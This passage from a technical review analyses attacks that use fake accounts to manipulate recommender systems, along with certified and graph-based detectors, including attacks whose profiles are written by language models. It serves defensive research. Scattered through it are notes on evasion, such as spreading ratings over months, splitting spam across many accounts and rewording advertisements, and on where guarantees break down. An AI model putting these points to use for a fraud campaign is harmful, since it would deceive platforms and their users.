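Ten fake users are about 1% of users, the injection rate in many of the attack experiments. At that rate, PORE guarantees 7% of its normal precision. Without an attack, the 943 recommendation lists contain about 1,900 correct recommendations in total, and PORE guarantees about 140 of them. The guarantee is more useful against three fake users, where bi-smoothing guarantees 39% of its normal precision and PORE 28%.

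Bi-smoothing's advantage is partly due to assuming a weaker attacker. Its figures hold only if each fake user submits at most ten ratings, while PORE's hold for any number. Ten is low for this dataset, where genuine users have rated 106 films on average. The fake profiles in *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* each covered at least 5% of the same 1,682 films, or 84 films, so this certificate wouldn't apply to them.

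Neither method's published certificates for recommendation come from a GNN. Jia and colleagues used an item-based recommender and one trained by Bayesian personalised ranking, and Lai and colleagues used an item-based one. Both proofs allow LightGCN as the base model, but neither paper tests its accuracy on so little data. Lai and colleagues did certify a graph convolutional network for node classification. On a citation graph of 2,995 papers, 55% of test nodes kept a provably correct label when an attacker could add ten nodes with five edges each before training. Each node has only one label, so this figure isn't comparable with the precision of a ten-item list.

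### What the guarantee costs

The theorem describes a vote among recommenders trained on all possible samples. There are more than 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 users from 1,000, so Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders in their main experiments and estimated the vote shares from those. They set the statistical margins so that the chance of overstating *r* for even one user is at most 0.1%. The recommenders can train in parallel, but the total training time grows in proportion to their number. On MovieLens-10M, training took so much computation that they cut the number to 1,000.

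The average loss of accuracy without an attack was small. On MovieLens 1M, precision fell from 0.270 to 0.263 with the item-based recommender and rose from 0.324 to 0.363 with the other one. These figures come from samples of 1,000 users, while the main certificates used samples of 500, which are more likely to contain no fakes. With ten fakes, about 42% of samples of 500 contain none, compared with only 16% of samples of 1,000. Jia and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack was similar for different sample sizes, so using smaller samples may reduce it only slightly.

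Averages may also hide worse results for niche items. If each sample contains a tenth of the users, an item with five genuine users is missing from 59% of samples, and no recommender trained on those samples can vote for it. Niche items, which are the easiest to promote with fake accounts, would then also be hard for genuine users to discover.

The method works poorly on large platforms if the number of fakes grows with the number of users. At an injection rate of 1%, a sample of 500 users contains about five fakes on average, and fewer than 1% of samples contain none. To keep about a third of samples free of fakes, the sample size *s* has to stay near 100 however large the platform is. On a platform with a million users, each person would then appear in one sample out of 10,000, so 100,000 recommenders would give that person about ten votes, far too few for a useful guarantee. If the attacker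 could create only ten accounts, the same platform could use samples of 100,000 users and still keep about 35% of them free of fakes.

### FRAUDAR's limit on hidden fraud

A certificate can also apply to a detector. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, presented at the KDD conference, search the user-item graph for a block of users and items with unusually many edges between them. Their method, which has no neural network, scores a block $S$ by

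$$g(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{inside}\ S} \frac{1}{\ln(|N_i| + 5)}$$

so edges to popular items count for less. FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose removal lowers the total edge weight least. It then returns the highest-scoring block, $\hat{S}$, from the sequence. Hooi and colleagues prove that $g(\hat{S})$ is at least half the score of the best block in the graph.

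Fake users can't lower this score by rating filler items. The edges from fake users to honest items lie outside the block of fakes and targets, and the weights inside the block depend only on the items' degrees, which the fillers don't change. If the weights depended on the users' degrees, fakes could look less suspicious by rating more items.

The limit on hidden fraud follows from the factor of one half. Suppose *m* fakes promote *k* targets and supply at least a share λ of each target's edges. A target then has at most *m*/λ edges in total, so each planted edge weighs at least $1/\ln(m/\lambda+5)$. Since no block scores more than $2g(\hat{S})$, the number of planted edges between the fakes and targets can't exceed

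$$2(m+k)\,g(\hat{S})\,\ln(m/\lambda + 5)$$

Hooi and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which excludes popular items that receive only a few fake ratings. The limit isn't very sensitive to λ. With 50 fake users, lowering λ to 0.04 raises the limit by only about half.

For TripAdvisor reviews, Hooi and colleagues state that 50 fake users promoting between 100 and 1,000 products would have to keep the density of their block, the share of possible user-product pairs that they rate, below 2% to escape detection. This limit looks too strict. An average product in this dataset has about 45 reviews, and that product and its reviewers alone form a block that scores 0.25. With that score, their own formula gives a limit of at least 3% for 100 products. Elsewhere they use a density of 5% as an example of a block that would stand out.

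Ordinary products weaken the guarantee further when the attacker has only one target. In the running example, four fakes rate one obscure item. A single honest product with four reviewers elsewhere on the platform scores 0.36, which puts FRAUDAR's limit at 4.7 edges or more. The fakes have four edges to the target, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that FRAUDAR will find them. The proof is most useful against a large group of accounts that share many targets. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable when fraudulent accounts are less synchronized, which makes their block less dense.

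### Certificates from 2026

Some recent work proves limits on how much misleading content can affect a recommender. *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026) studies new items, which the recommender has to judge by their content because they have no interaction records. A seller can exploit this by changing the cover or title. The paper's method, EFR, limits how much an item can gain from such changes. At its main setting, the certified limit was 7.5 points, 1.4 times the gain from the strongest attack tested, so the limit is fairly tight. Overall NDCG@10 stayed within 4% of the undefended system's. The guarantee covers sellers who write their own product descriptions, but it doesn't limit what fake users can do.

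Other researchers are working on poisoning certificates for more general settings. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers GNNs whose training labels and edges an attacker may corrupt. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) is about finding exact limits by solving an optimisation problem.

### Counting accounts

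PORE's guarantee is the same whether a person, a script or a language model writes the fake profiles. The set $\mathcal{L}(M,e)$ contains every possible set of ratings from *e* accounts, so better imitation of genuine users can't weaken the guarantee. The same is true of Bi-smoothing as long as each account stays within its edge limit.

Jia and colleagues justify the limit *e* on the number of fake accounts by the resources an attacker needs to register and maintain them. If automation reduces those resources, an attacker can exceed the limit, and the certificate then no longer gives any guarantee. Attackers can control huge numbers of accounts even without language models. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* cites a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo in which three million fraudulent accounts followed just 20 others. An operator who relies on a certificate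 therefore also has to make accounts hard to obtain, for example by requiring a separate phone number for each one.

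## Evidence from working platforms

On a working platform, fraudsters change their methods when the operator removes their posts, and some spammers are otherwise ordinary customers. Experiments with planted profiles don't reproduce either of these conditions. *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a graph-based detector in daily use at Xianyu, Alibaba's Chinese app for second-hand goods.

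### Spam comments at Xianyu

People on Xianyu usually comment before buying, to ask about an item or negotiate a discount. The detector therefore looks for advertisements, such as a promise of easy money with a contact on the messaging app WeChat, rather than fake praise. This makes the detector indirect evidence about recommenders, although its main graph has the same form as theirs.

That graph, the Xianyu Graph, has users and items as nodes and comments as edges. A small text network produces each comment's initial embedding. During aggregation, a user's embedding incorporates the user's comments and the items they were posted on, while an item's embedding incorporates its comments and the users who wrote them. Each comment's embedding then combines its text with its author and item. To limit computation, each node uses at most 16 comments, selected as the closest in time to the comment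 being classified.

A spammer can avoid having many suspicious neighbours in the Xianyu Graph by posting only a few comments from each of many accounts. Li and colleagues therefore built a Comment Graph, which links similar comments from anywhere on the platform. They removed exact duplicates, linked each remaining comment to the comments with the closest embeddings, and dropped pairs with the same author or item because the Xianyu Graph already connects those. The Comment Graph can therefore link "Add my vx" and "Add my wx", two disguised requests for contact on WeChat, even if different accounts posted them under different items.

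The offline test used 37.3 million comments by 9.2 million users on 25.1 million items. Human experts had marked 74,213 comments as spam and 1.73 million as regular. Xianyu won't deploy a detector with a precision below 90%, so the table compares detection rates at that precision.

| Detector | Spam caught |
|---|---|
| Earlier system (text, user and item features) | 54.9% |
| Xianyu Graph, one layer | 66.9% |
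| Xianyu Graph, two layers | 67.0% |
| Both graphs | 71.0% |

For every 1,000 spam comments, the full system catches 710 instead of 549, and the number of honest comments wrongly flagged rises from about 61 to 79. Most of the gain comes from a single layer of aggregation. The data were split at random, so comments from the same campaign can appear in both the training and test sets, which probably makes all the detectors look better than they would against a new campaign.

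A comparison on the live platform partly answers that concern. Li and colleagues ran the earlier system, the one-layer version and the full system in production, and human experts checked that each worked at 90% precision. The full system consistently found the most spam and the earlier system the least. Running all three on the same platform matters because, if one system had just replaced another, a rise in removals could have meant only that there was more spam.

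### What deployment revealed

Some of the spam the earlier system missed contained nothing suspicious in its text. One comment, for example, invited readers to look at the author's profile photo, which held the advertisement. The detector didn't examine photos, but it caught the comment through the author's other posts. Spam the earlier system missed had an average of 2.60 spam neighbours in the Xianyu Graph, and the missed spam that the one-layer version caught had an average of 3.24.

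The Comment Graph helped catch spam spread across many accounts. Spam comments that only the full system caught had about 37 spam neighbours in this graph on average, compared with 17 for all the spam that the one-layer version missed. Many were coupon messages from people who earn a reward when someone uses their invitation code. These people post few comments and may not be malicious, so they don't fit the division into genuine and fake users that experiments with planted attacks assume.

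Xianyu rebuilds both graphs every day from about a month of logs. Eight servers with 300 GB of memory each hold the data, and eight machines with one graphics processor each do the computation. Fetching data over the network took about 41% of the computing machines' time until the engineers stored frequently used data locally. Training on the offline dataset took two hours. The platform deletes the spam it detects and may disable the accounts behind it. Staff review complaints from punished users, reverse mistakes, and add the results to the training data.

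### Manipulated clicks at Taobao

*Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on the recommendations themselves at Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. In this attack, called "Ride Item's Coattails", fake users click on both popular products and a low-quality one, as in a bandwagon attack, so that the recommender offers the low-quality product to people who like the popular ones.

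The RICD detector searches for groups of users who have nearly all clicked on the same set of products. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later compared it with GFDN, a graph neural network that classifies individual clicks. GFDN starts with features for each user's activity and each product's popularity. It then sorts users into 32 communities, estimates the probability that each user is a fraudster, and uses that estimate and information about the product to classify each click.

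The larger of two datasets had 3.1 million clicks by almost a million users. On it, GFDN reached an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.65 for RICD, and FRAUDAR did no better than flagging every click. On the other dataset, from a public competition, GFDN had an F1 of 0.72 and a precision of 0.62.

GFDN's high score on the larger dataset is partly due to how Yu and colleagues labelled the clicks. About 96% of the clicks have no label and don't count in the score. Clicks by users who clicked only once, or on products that received only one click, were automatically labelled honest. At its best setting, RICD just flags every click by a user who clicked on at least two products. That rule caught all the labelled fraud with a precision of 48%, which implies that it correctly cleared about 81% of the clicks labelled honest. Adding a minimum number of clicks per product, and tuning both limits for the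 best result, gave an F1 of 0.81 without any learning. GFDN scored considerably higher, but simple rules could already do much of the task.

Fraud made up about 15% of the labelled clicks in that test. If 1% of clicks were fraudulent and GFDN's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 93% to about 42%. Yu and colleagues say that GFDN helps Taobao find more attacks at lower cost, but all their measurements come from offline tests.

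### Detection speed and neighbouring kinds of abuse

A detector also has to work quickly, because fraud can cause damage before the next scan. *Spade* (2022) presents case studies from Grab, a Southeast Asian delivery and payments company, including merchants who recruited people to make fictitious purchases. In these examples, detectors that rescan the whole graph don't find fraud that begins during a scan until the next round, about 60 seconds after the first scan started. Spade is designed to detect fraud in real time as the graph changes. An investigation found that most transactions by the accounts it flagged were fraudulent.

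Other recent work applies graphs to related problems. *PromoGuardian* (2025) uses a GNN with several kinds of relation to detect promotion abuse, and *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) combines weak risk signals with structural information. *Non-Intrusive Graph-Based Bot Detection for E-Commerce Using Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) builds a graph of browsing sessions and web pages from ordinary server logs, so visitors don't have to solve CAPTCHAs. It reports gains over a classifier that examines each session separately, and includes simulated tests with altered edges and with sessions and pages not seen in training. Such a detector could catch fake accounts before they leave a rating, but it would miss people paid to click by hand.

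### CARE-GNN and the choice of neighbours

Most academic researchers can't test their methods inside a platform, so they use public data with fraud labels. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used two such datasets to test CARE-GNN, which detects fraudsters who surround themselves with honest neighbours.

The Yelp graph has 45,954 hotel and restaurant reviews as its nodes, 14.5% of them labelled as spam. It connects reviews that share an author, give the same business the same star rating, or cover the same business in the same month. The Amazon graph has 11,944 reviewers of musical instruments as its nodes, 9.5% of them labelled fraudulent. It connects people who reviewed the same product, gave the same star rating within a week, or wrote similar text.

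In the Yelp data, only about 5% of a spam review's neighbours with the same business and rating are also spam. Dou and colleagues treat this as evidence of camouflage, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately disguised the reviews. A single spam review of a popular hotel would have hundreds of honest neighbours without any disguise, and because only 14.5% of all the reviews are spam, most of its neighbours would be honest even if reviews were linked at random.

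Whatever the cause, averaging over such neighbours makes a spam review look honest. Comparing raw features doesn't solve the problem, because the average similarity between linked reviews is 0.83 for the same author and 0.79 for the same business and month, even though these two relations differ greatly in how often they join spam to spam. CARE-GNN instead learns from the labels which differences matter. A small network $m$ looks at each node's own features $\mathbf{h}$ and gives it a suspicion score, and the similarity between nodes *v* and *w* is

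$$S(v,w) = 1 - \left|\tanh m(\mathbf{h}_v) - \tanh m(\mathbf{h}_w)\right|$$

so two nodes are similar if they look equally suspicious, even when their features differ.

For each relation *r*, CARE-GNN keeps a fraction $p_r$ of each node's neighbours, those most similar to it. Suppose a spam review has a suspicion score of 0.9 and its four neighbours score 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. Keeping half of them leaves the first two and raises the neighbours' average score from 0.4 to 0.75.

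The share $p_r$ starts at a half. After each pass over the training data, the model raises it by 0.02 if the selected neighbours are at least as similar on average as in the previous pass, and lowers it by 0.02 otherwise. Keeping more neighbours tends to bring in less similar ones, which pushes the share back down. Once the share has moved back and forth for about ten passes, the model stops changing it. Dou and colleagues calculate the shares from fraudulent nodes only and then apply them to every node. The model averages the selected neighbours' embeddings within each relation, multiplies each average by that relation's $p_r$, and adds the results to the node's own embedding.

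The method depends on the network's initial scores. If the network had mistakenly given the spam review in the example a score of 0.1, CARE-GNN would have kept the neighbours with scores of 0.1 and 0, and their average would have fallen to 0.05. The filter would have discarded the higher-scoring neighbours that could have corrected the mistake. Similarly, if an honest reviewer initially looks suspicious, the filter can discard the low-scoring neighbours that would have lowered the reviewer's score.

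The table gives AUROC when 40% of the nodes are available for training. A score of 50% is equivalent to guessing.

| Detector | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Graph convolutional network | 52.5% | 74.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 54.0% | 75.3% |
| GraphConsis | 62.1% | 85.5% |
| CARE-GNN | 75.7% | 89.7% |

GraphConsis also filters neighbours, but by a measure of feature similarity that isn't learned from labels. The ordinary GNNs hardly beat guessing on Yelp, which is good evidence that the choice of neighbours matters there. CARE-GNN also needed few labels, reaching 71.3% on Yelp and 89.5% on Amazon when trained on only 5% of the nodes.

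The Amazon result is weaker evidence about the value of graphs, because the small network that scores each user separately did about as well there as the complete GNN. Dou and colleagues explain that the input features already contain enough information. Even on Yelp, when CARE-GNN compares an honest review with a spam one, it ranks the honest review as more suspicious about a quarter of the time. The scores date from 2020 and may not be the current best. The study doesn't report false-alarm rates, so its scores can't be used to calculate how many honest reviews a platform would wrongly remove.

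### Where the fraud labels come from

Yelp uses its own filter to decide which reviews to recommend. The Yelp dataset labels the filtered reviews as spam and the recommended ones as legitimate, so a detector's score on this dataset measures its agreement with the filter.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the filter removes 60 of them along with 20 honest ones. If the filter's decisions are used as labels, a model that copies them exactly will score 100% on both precision and detection rate, although its true figures are 75% and 60%. A better model might flag 90 of the fakes, including the 60 that the filter caught, and no honest reviews. Its true figures would be 100% and 90%, but it would score only 67% and 75% on these labels, so the benchmark would rank it below the model that copies the filter.

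This is more serious for CARE-GNN because it uses the labels to choose neighbours as well as to classify reviews. If the filter always misses a type of fraud, the similarity network learns to treat such reviews as honest. GraphRfi has a similar weakness when planted users are labelled "genuine".

Each dataset has its own likely labelling errors.

| Data | Source of the labels | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
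| Xianyu comments | Human experts and reviewed complaints | Spam that the experts didn't recognise |
| Taobao clicks | Experts, dense groups of clicks and hired attackers | Honest customers in dense groups |
| Yelp reviews | Yelp's filter | Any mistake the filter makes |
| Amazon reviewers | Votes by readers | Sincere but unpopular reviewers, and convincing fakes |

Dou and colleagues label Amazon reviewers by their share of "helpful" votes, as GraphRfi's developers did, but with stricter cutoffs of 80% and 20%. If the 25 input features include these votes, the scores are inflated in the same way as GraphRfi's.

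Some of the Taobao labels come from dense groups of users and products that experts examined. Yu and colleagues marked clicks in these groups as attacks even when the experts weren't fully convinced, which favours detectors that look for dense groups. Other labels come from buyers and sellers whom Taobao hired to carry out attacks as instructed. Those labels are certain, but the fraud is staged, so this part of the evidence resembles an experiment with planted attacks on a live platform.

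Complaints correct only some of the detector's errors, because spammers have no reason to complain when their advertisements stay up, as customers do when Xianyu wrongly deletes their comments. Experts could estimate how much spam the detector misses by checking a random sample of the comments it passed. If spam is as common on the platform as in the labelled data and the detector catches 71% of it, a sample of 10,000 passed comments would contain about 120 missed advertisements.

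### What the detectors did for users

Neither Li and colleagues at Xianyu nor Yu and colleagues at Taobao compared a defended platform with an undefended one. Li and colleagues ran a detector in every condition and counted the spam found, but not how many people still saw or answered an advertisement. Yu and colleagues tested GFDN by counting correctly classified clicks, although the attack is meant to change recommendation lists.

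A platform could measure how flagged clicks affect its recommendations without exposing customers to fraud. It could train one copy of its recommender on all clicks and another without the flagged ones, then count how many people each copy recommends the suspected target to. A large difference would show that the flagged clicks affected the recommendations, but wouldn't prove that they were fraudulent. The same test could show whether removing the flagged clicks hides legitimate niche products from interested people.

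These studies also can't show how well the detectors handle accounts run by language models. The Xianyu, Yelp and Amazon studies all appeared by 2020, so the fraud they examined came mostly from people and simpler programs. Dou and colleagues listed text generators as one way to disguise a fake review, but their data don't identify reviews written that way. Xianyu's Comment Graph relies on advertisements in the same campaign resembling one another, and a language model could word each one differently. It is unclear whether the embeddings would still place those advertisements close together.

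## Experiments with fake users run by language models

In most experiments so far, the fake profiles came from a formula or a trained generator, and many detectors look for traces of that process. A language model can instead invent a customer, choose products this customer might buy, rate them and write a different review of each. Agent4SR, the attack by Gu and colleagues, works broadly this way. The attack removes some, but not all, of the evidence that detectors use.

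### What changes and what may remain

The review text changes most, because a language model can word each review differently while staying on topic. Rating statistics probably become less useful for detecting fake users too. The random attack's ratings often differ from other people's opinions of the same items, whereas a language model can use a novel's reputation to give it a believable rating without any of the platform's data. The filler items also fit together better, because the model chooses them all in the role of a single invented customer.

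However well fake accounts imitate customers, they all still have to interact with the same item to promote it. In the running example, the four fakes still supply 80% of the obscure item's incoming weight. Better-written reviews make no difference to LightGCN because it doesn't use review text.

However, Gu and colleagues define their attack for a single target item, which gives a group detector less evidence than a batch that promotes several obscure items together.

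Timing may also remain a useful signal. An attacker who wants quick results needs the ratings to arrive close together, which looks different from genuine buyers' ratings arriving gradually. But an attacker willing to wait can spread the accounts over months. In an experiment, the researcher simulating the attack chooses the timing.

### Detectors tested on Agent4SR

Gu and colleagues ran Agent4SR with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Amazon data for books, car products and pet supplies. The datasets had between 880 and 3,441 genuine users, and the fakes numbered 5% of that, or about 44 to 172 accounts. They then tried to detect the fakes with FAP, which spreads suspicion from known fakes, and with a 2018 method that combines a Bayesian model with user embeddings. Both detectors did worse on Agent4SR's profiles than on those of any other attack in the comparison. The paper plots precision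 and recall without listing the values, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

Both detectors were built for ratings. Gu and colleagues treat the detection of generated text as outside their scope, and they didn't run a GNN detector or test timing. FAP had also performed badly against older attacks in *RecAD*. The experiment is reasonable evidence that Agent4SR's ratings look more natural than those of the textbook attacks, but it doesn't show whether a detector with more information would find the accounts.

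On the books data, with a matrix factorisation recommender, Agent4SR put its target in 18.9% of top-ten lists, compared with 10.0% for the random attack and 18.9% for a much simpler rule-based attack. When the recommender used reviews as well as ratings, Agent4SR's hit rate was only 0.3% to 2.7%, though this was still the highest of any attack in five of the six tests. None of the four recommenders was a GNN. Gu, Liu and colleagues later published the attack as AgentSA at the WSDM conference, in *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026).

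### A language model as auditor

*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for the defence. The detector uses the titles and descriptions of the items in a user's history, but not reviews, to assess whether the combination of items looks like a real person's.

Running a language model on every user would be expensive, so a first stage picks out suspects. It flags users whose records are unusually similar to another user's or contain an unusually large share of unpopular items. Everyone else counts as genuine, so the language model never checks a fake user who gets past this stage.

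In the second stage, Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open model, without further training. They then used reinforcement learning to train a far smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer "real" or "fake". The training rewarded correct answers and penalised missing a fake user more than flagging an honest one. The trained model is called SemanticShield.

The experiments used LightGCN as the recommender, with 1% fake users promoting five items. The table gives detection rates, with false-alarm rates in brackets, averaged over six attacks. GAGE clusters graph embeddings to look for groups of fake users.

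| Detector | MovieLens 1M | MIND (news) | Amazon clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAP | 95.0% (1.6%) | 86.4% (1.7%) | 76.9% (1.8%) |
| GAGE | 40.3% (24.9%) | 83.3% (5.3%) | 88.9% (6.5%) |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 92.7% (0.7%) | 86.1% (1.0%) | 91.6% (2.3%) |
| SemanticShield | 100% (0.07%) | 99.4% (0.24%) | 99.7% (0.51%) |

If 1% of users were fake, SemanticShield's rates would imply a precision of about 93% on MovieLens, 81% on the news data and 66% on the clothing data. FAP's precision on MovieLens would be only 37%, even though its false-alarm rate looks low. FAP did far better here than in *RecAD*, so its earlier failures may have depended on its setup in that study.

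Li and colleagues also tested SemanticShield on two attacks that they had left out of its training, a test that AutoDAP lacked. It caught 97% to 100% of the fake users, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.51%. This is good evidence that it can recognise unfamiliar attacks of the older kind.

However, none of the eight attacks used a language model to choose items. Their generators work from patterns in the interaction data, so they may combine items that no single person would want, and the auditor can detect this from the items' titles. Agent4SR chooses items to suit an invented customer, which could remove the inconsistency that SemanticShield is designed to detect. Li and colleagues didn't test SemanticShield on such profiles.

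### How TH-GNN works

The detector in *TH-GNN*, a preprint from August 2026, combines the user-item graph with review text and timing. The idea is that a fake user that looks normal in one respect may still look odd in another.

Its graph has nodes for users, items and reviews. Each review adds a node and three edges, which join the user to the review, the review to the item, and the user to the item. All three edges carry the time of the review. A user node starts with five statistics: the number of reviews, the mean and spread of the ratings, how long the account has been active, and the average gap between reviews. Item nodes start with similar statistics plus catalogue data such as price. Review nodes start with a zero, because the text enters the model later.

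LightGCN fixes the weight of each message by the degrees of the two nodes. TH-GNN learns the weights instead, by a method called attention. It gives the message from a node *s* to a node *d* the score

$$a_{sd} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_d^{\top} W_r\, \mathbf{k}_s}{\sqrt{32}} + \varphi(\Delta t_{sd})$$

Here $\mathbf{q}_d$ and $\mathbf{k}_s$ are learned transformations of the two nodes' embeddings, $W_r$ is a learned matrix for that type of edge, and $\varphi$ depends on the elapsed time $\Delta t_{sd}$. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

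$$w_{sd} = \frac{e^{a_{sd}}}{\sum_{s'} e^{a_{s'd}}}$$

The function $\varphi$ is a weighted sum of sine and cosine waves with learned frequencies, so training can make the model give more or less weight to different lengths of time. If two neighbours have equal scores, each gets half the weight, and raising $\varphi$ by 1 for one of them increases its share to 73%.

In this formula, the time term $\varphi$ can only shift weight between neighbours whose elapsed times differ. If $\varphi$ has the same value for all of a node's neighbours, it cancels out of the fraction. The term may therefore have no effect on the weights of an item's ratings when they all arrive together.

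A separate timing module takes the gaps between each user's successive reviews, on a logarithmic scale, and feeds them to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that processes a sequence one step at a time. This can detect an account that posts twenty reviews in an hour. It can't detect whether other accounts were posting in the same hour, because it uses only the gaps and processes one user at a time.

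The model uses RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to turn each review and item description into an embedding. It then averages the embeddings of the user's reviews and, separately, those of the items reviewed. Another attention step uses the user's graph embedding to set how much of each average to include. A final network combines the result with the output of the timing module and gives the probability that the user is fake. Because the reviews are averaged, one strange review among twelve contributes only a twelfth of the user's review embedding.

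The published equations are unclear in two places. All three types of edge lead away from the user or towards the item, and a node receives messages only along incoming edges. As written, the equations would send users no messages, so the model would get no information about them from the graph. The code presumably adds edges in the other direction. The preprint also defines $\Delta t_{sd}$ as the difference between the times of two nodes, although it gives times only to edges.

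### Checking TH-GNN's figures

The preprint reports tests on four datasets with five attacks, including Agent4SR, at injection rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%. TH-GNN's mean F1 was 0.870 overall and 0.825 on Agent4SR's profiles, where SemanticShield, the best of the three other detectors, scored 0.716. These results don't agree with the other figures in the same preprint, which makes them less encouraging.

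At an injection rate of 1%, TH-GNN had an average detection rate of 0.896, a false-alarm rate of 0.041 and an F1 of 0.872 across all datasets and attacks. MovieLens 1M has 6,040 genuine users, so 1% is about 60 fakes. At those rates, TH-GNN would catch 54 fakes and wrongly flag 248 genuine users. By the formula given earlier, its precision would be 0.18 and its F1 about 0.30.

The main results average over all three injection rates. For Agent4SR on MovieLens, they give a detection rate of 0.830, a false-alarm rate of 0.044 and an F1 of 0.821. Higher injection rates don't explain that F1, because even if every test had used 5% fakes, the detection and false-alarm rates would give only 0.61.

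The most innocent explanation is that the test sets contained many more fakes than the stated rates imply. An F1 of 0.872 would need about one fake for every four genuine users. The preprint doesn't mention rebalancing the test sets, and if it happened, the comparisons between injection rates would mean little. Rebalancing also wouldn't explain why the implied proportion of fakes differs between detectors that should have been tested on the same accounts. For the random attack on MovieLens, it is 27 fakes per 100 genuine users for TH-GNN, 34 for the statistical detector, 25 for SemanticShield and 30 for Anti-FakeU. Averaging over several runs could account for some of this difference.

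The false-alarm rates are stranger still. The table gives the values for MovieLens.

| Attack | TH-GNN | SemanticShield | Anti-FakeU | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.2% | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.5% |
| Bandwagon | 3.5% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 9.5% |
| AUSH | 3.8% | 8.2% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| GraphAttack | 4.1% | 8.9% | 10.2% | 11.5% |
| Agent4SR | 4.4% | 9.6% | 11.0% | 12.5% |

The values for the two Amazon datasets and Yelp are identical. The datasets range from about 6,000 users to 294,000, and from dense film ratings to sparse clothing reviews. Each detector's detection rate also rises by an equal step from one attack to the next, and for any given detector and attack, the difference between detection rate and F1 is the same on all four datasets. Separate measurements would hardly ever produce such a pattern, and the preprint includes no comment on it.

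The preprint's results for SemanticShield contradict its description of the detector. According to the preprint, SemanticShield compares the text of a user's reviews with that of typical users, and does no better than chance when there are no reviews. MovieLens has no reviews, yet the preprint reports an F1 between 0.71 and 0.80 there. Guessing can't produce such scores, even if one account in five is fake. The description is also wrong, because SemanticShield, as built by Li and colleagues, uses item titles and descriptions. They reported a detection rate of 100% on MovieLens with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. The 0.716 may therefore belong to another detector, and the claimed lead over SemanticShield is unsupported.

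The reference list also contains errors. It attributes Agent4SR to a 2024 conference paper by a group led by Yudong Zhang instead of to Gu and colleagues. The Anti-FakeU entry has the wrong authors and year, and still contains a note to confirm the page range.

The description of the attacks is also hard to believe. Each fake profile has a budget of 10% of the catalogue, which is about 2,300 items in the Amazon clothing data, where a genuine user has about seven reviews on average. If the fakes used their whole budget, anyone could find them by counting reviews. TH-GNN has that count as an input, so an F1 of about 0.82 would be surprisingly low. Elsewhere the preprint states that Agent4SR writes 10 to 20 reviews per profile, so the budget may be only an upper limit.

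The reported scores shouldn't count as evidence that a GNN can detect accounts run by language models, because the preprint has too many inconsistencies. The design may still be sound. The preprint links to its code and data splits, so other researchers could rerun the tests and count the fake accounts directly.

### Where the timing signal comes from

The preprint's evidence for the importance of timing comes from tests that remove or simplify parts of TH-GNN. At 1% fakes, F1 fell from 0.872 to 0.839 without the text, to 0.830 with a simpler graph network, and to 0.821 without the timing information. Timing therefore appears to be the most useful signal, though these scores have the same problems as the rest.

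But the experimenters may have created that timing signal themselves. The random and bandwagon attacks specify which items a fake user rates and what ratings it gives, but not when it gives them. Adding these profiles to a dataset with timestamps means inventing a time for every rating, and the detector can then learn to recognise the invented schedule. According to the preprint, the classic attacks have a flat timeline that is already distinctive. That timeline is a product of the simulation, and a real attacker could choose a different one.

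The preprint doesn't state the schedule of the fake reviews. It divides the data by time, with the first 70% for training and the last 20% for testing. If the fake reviews came in one short burst, they would all fall into a single period, and the detector would have none to train on or none to be tested on. So they must have been spread over the years or repeated in several waves, unless the labelled users were divided in some other way. Some of these patterns would be easier for the timing module to recognise than others.

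A fairer test would give each fake user the timestamps of a randomly chosen genuine user. Any remaining accuracy would have to come from the graph, the text or the ratings. The experimenters could then shorten the campaign from a year to a month to a day, and record the length at which the detector starts to flag it. The result would show operators how much the detector slows an attacker down. If 50 accounts can rate a product undetected over a year but not over a week, the detector has delayed the attack without preventing it. The preprint leaves attacks with adaptive timing to future work.

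### Results against a coordinated attack

In September 2026, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues reported in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* that the graph detector DHAGCN had an F1 of 0.89 against AgentSA on MovieLens 100K, but 0.34 against a newer attack whose accounts coordinate and adapt.

DHAGCN's accuracy against the newer attack was 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin for each account. Together, the accuracy, precision and recall imply that 49% of the accounts in the test were fake, and that the detector flagged 33% of the fakes and 59% of the genuine users. If the fakes were indistinguishable from genuine users, it would have flagged the same share of both groups, so it must have rated the fakes as more normal than the genuine users.

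This can happen when a detector has learned its cues from other attacks and the new accounts show those cues less often than genuine users do. But in that case, its false-alarm rate should stay much the same, since the genuine users come from the same dataset. The figures imply that DHAGCN flagged about 6% of genuine users against AgentSA and 59% against the newer attack. Retraining on the new data might explain the jump, and so might a mistake in the labels or the threshold. All five detectors had accuracies between 0.33 and 0.40 against the newer attack on all five datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss why these are below one half. I would therefore be wary of the exact scores, although a coordinated attack is plausibly harder to detect.

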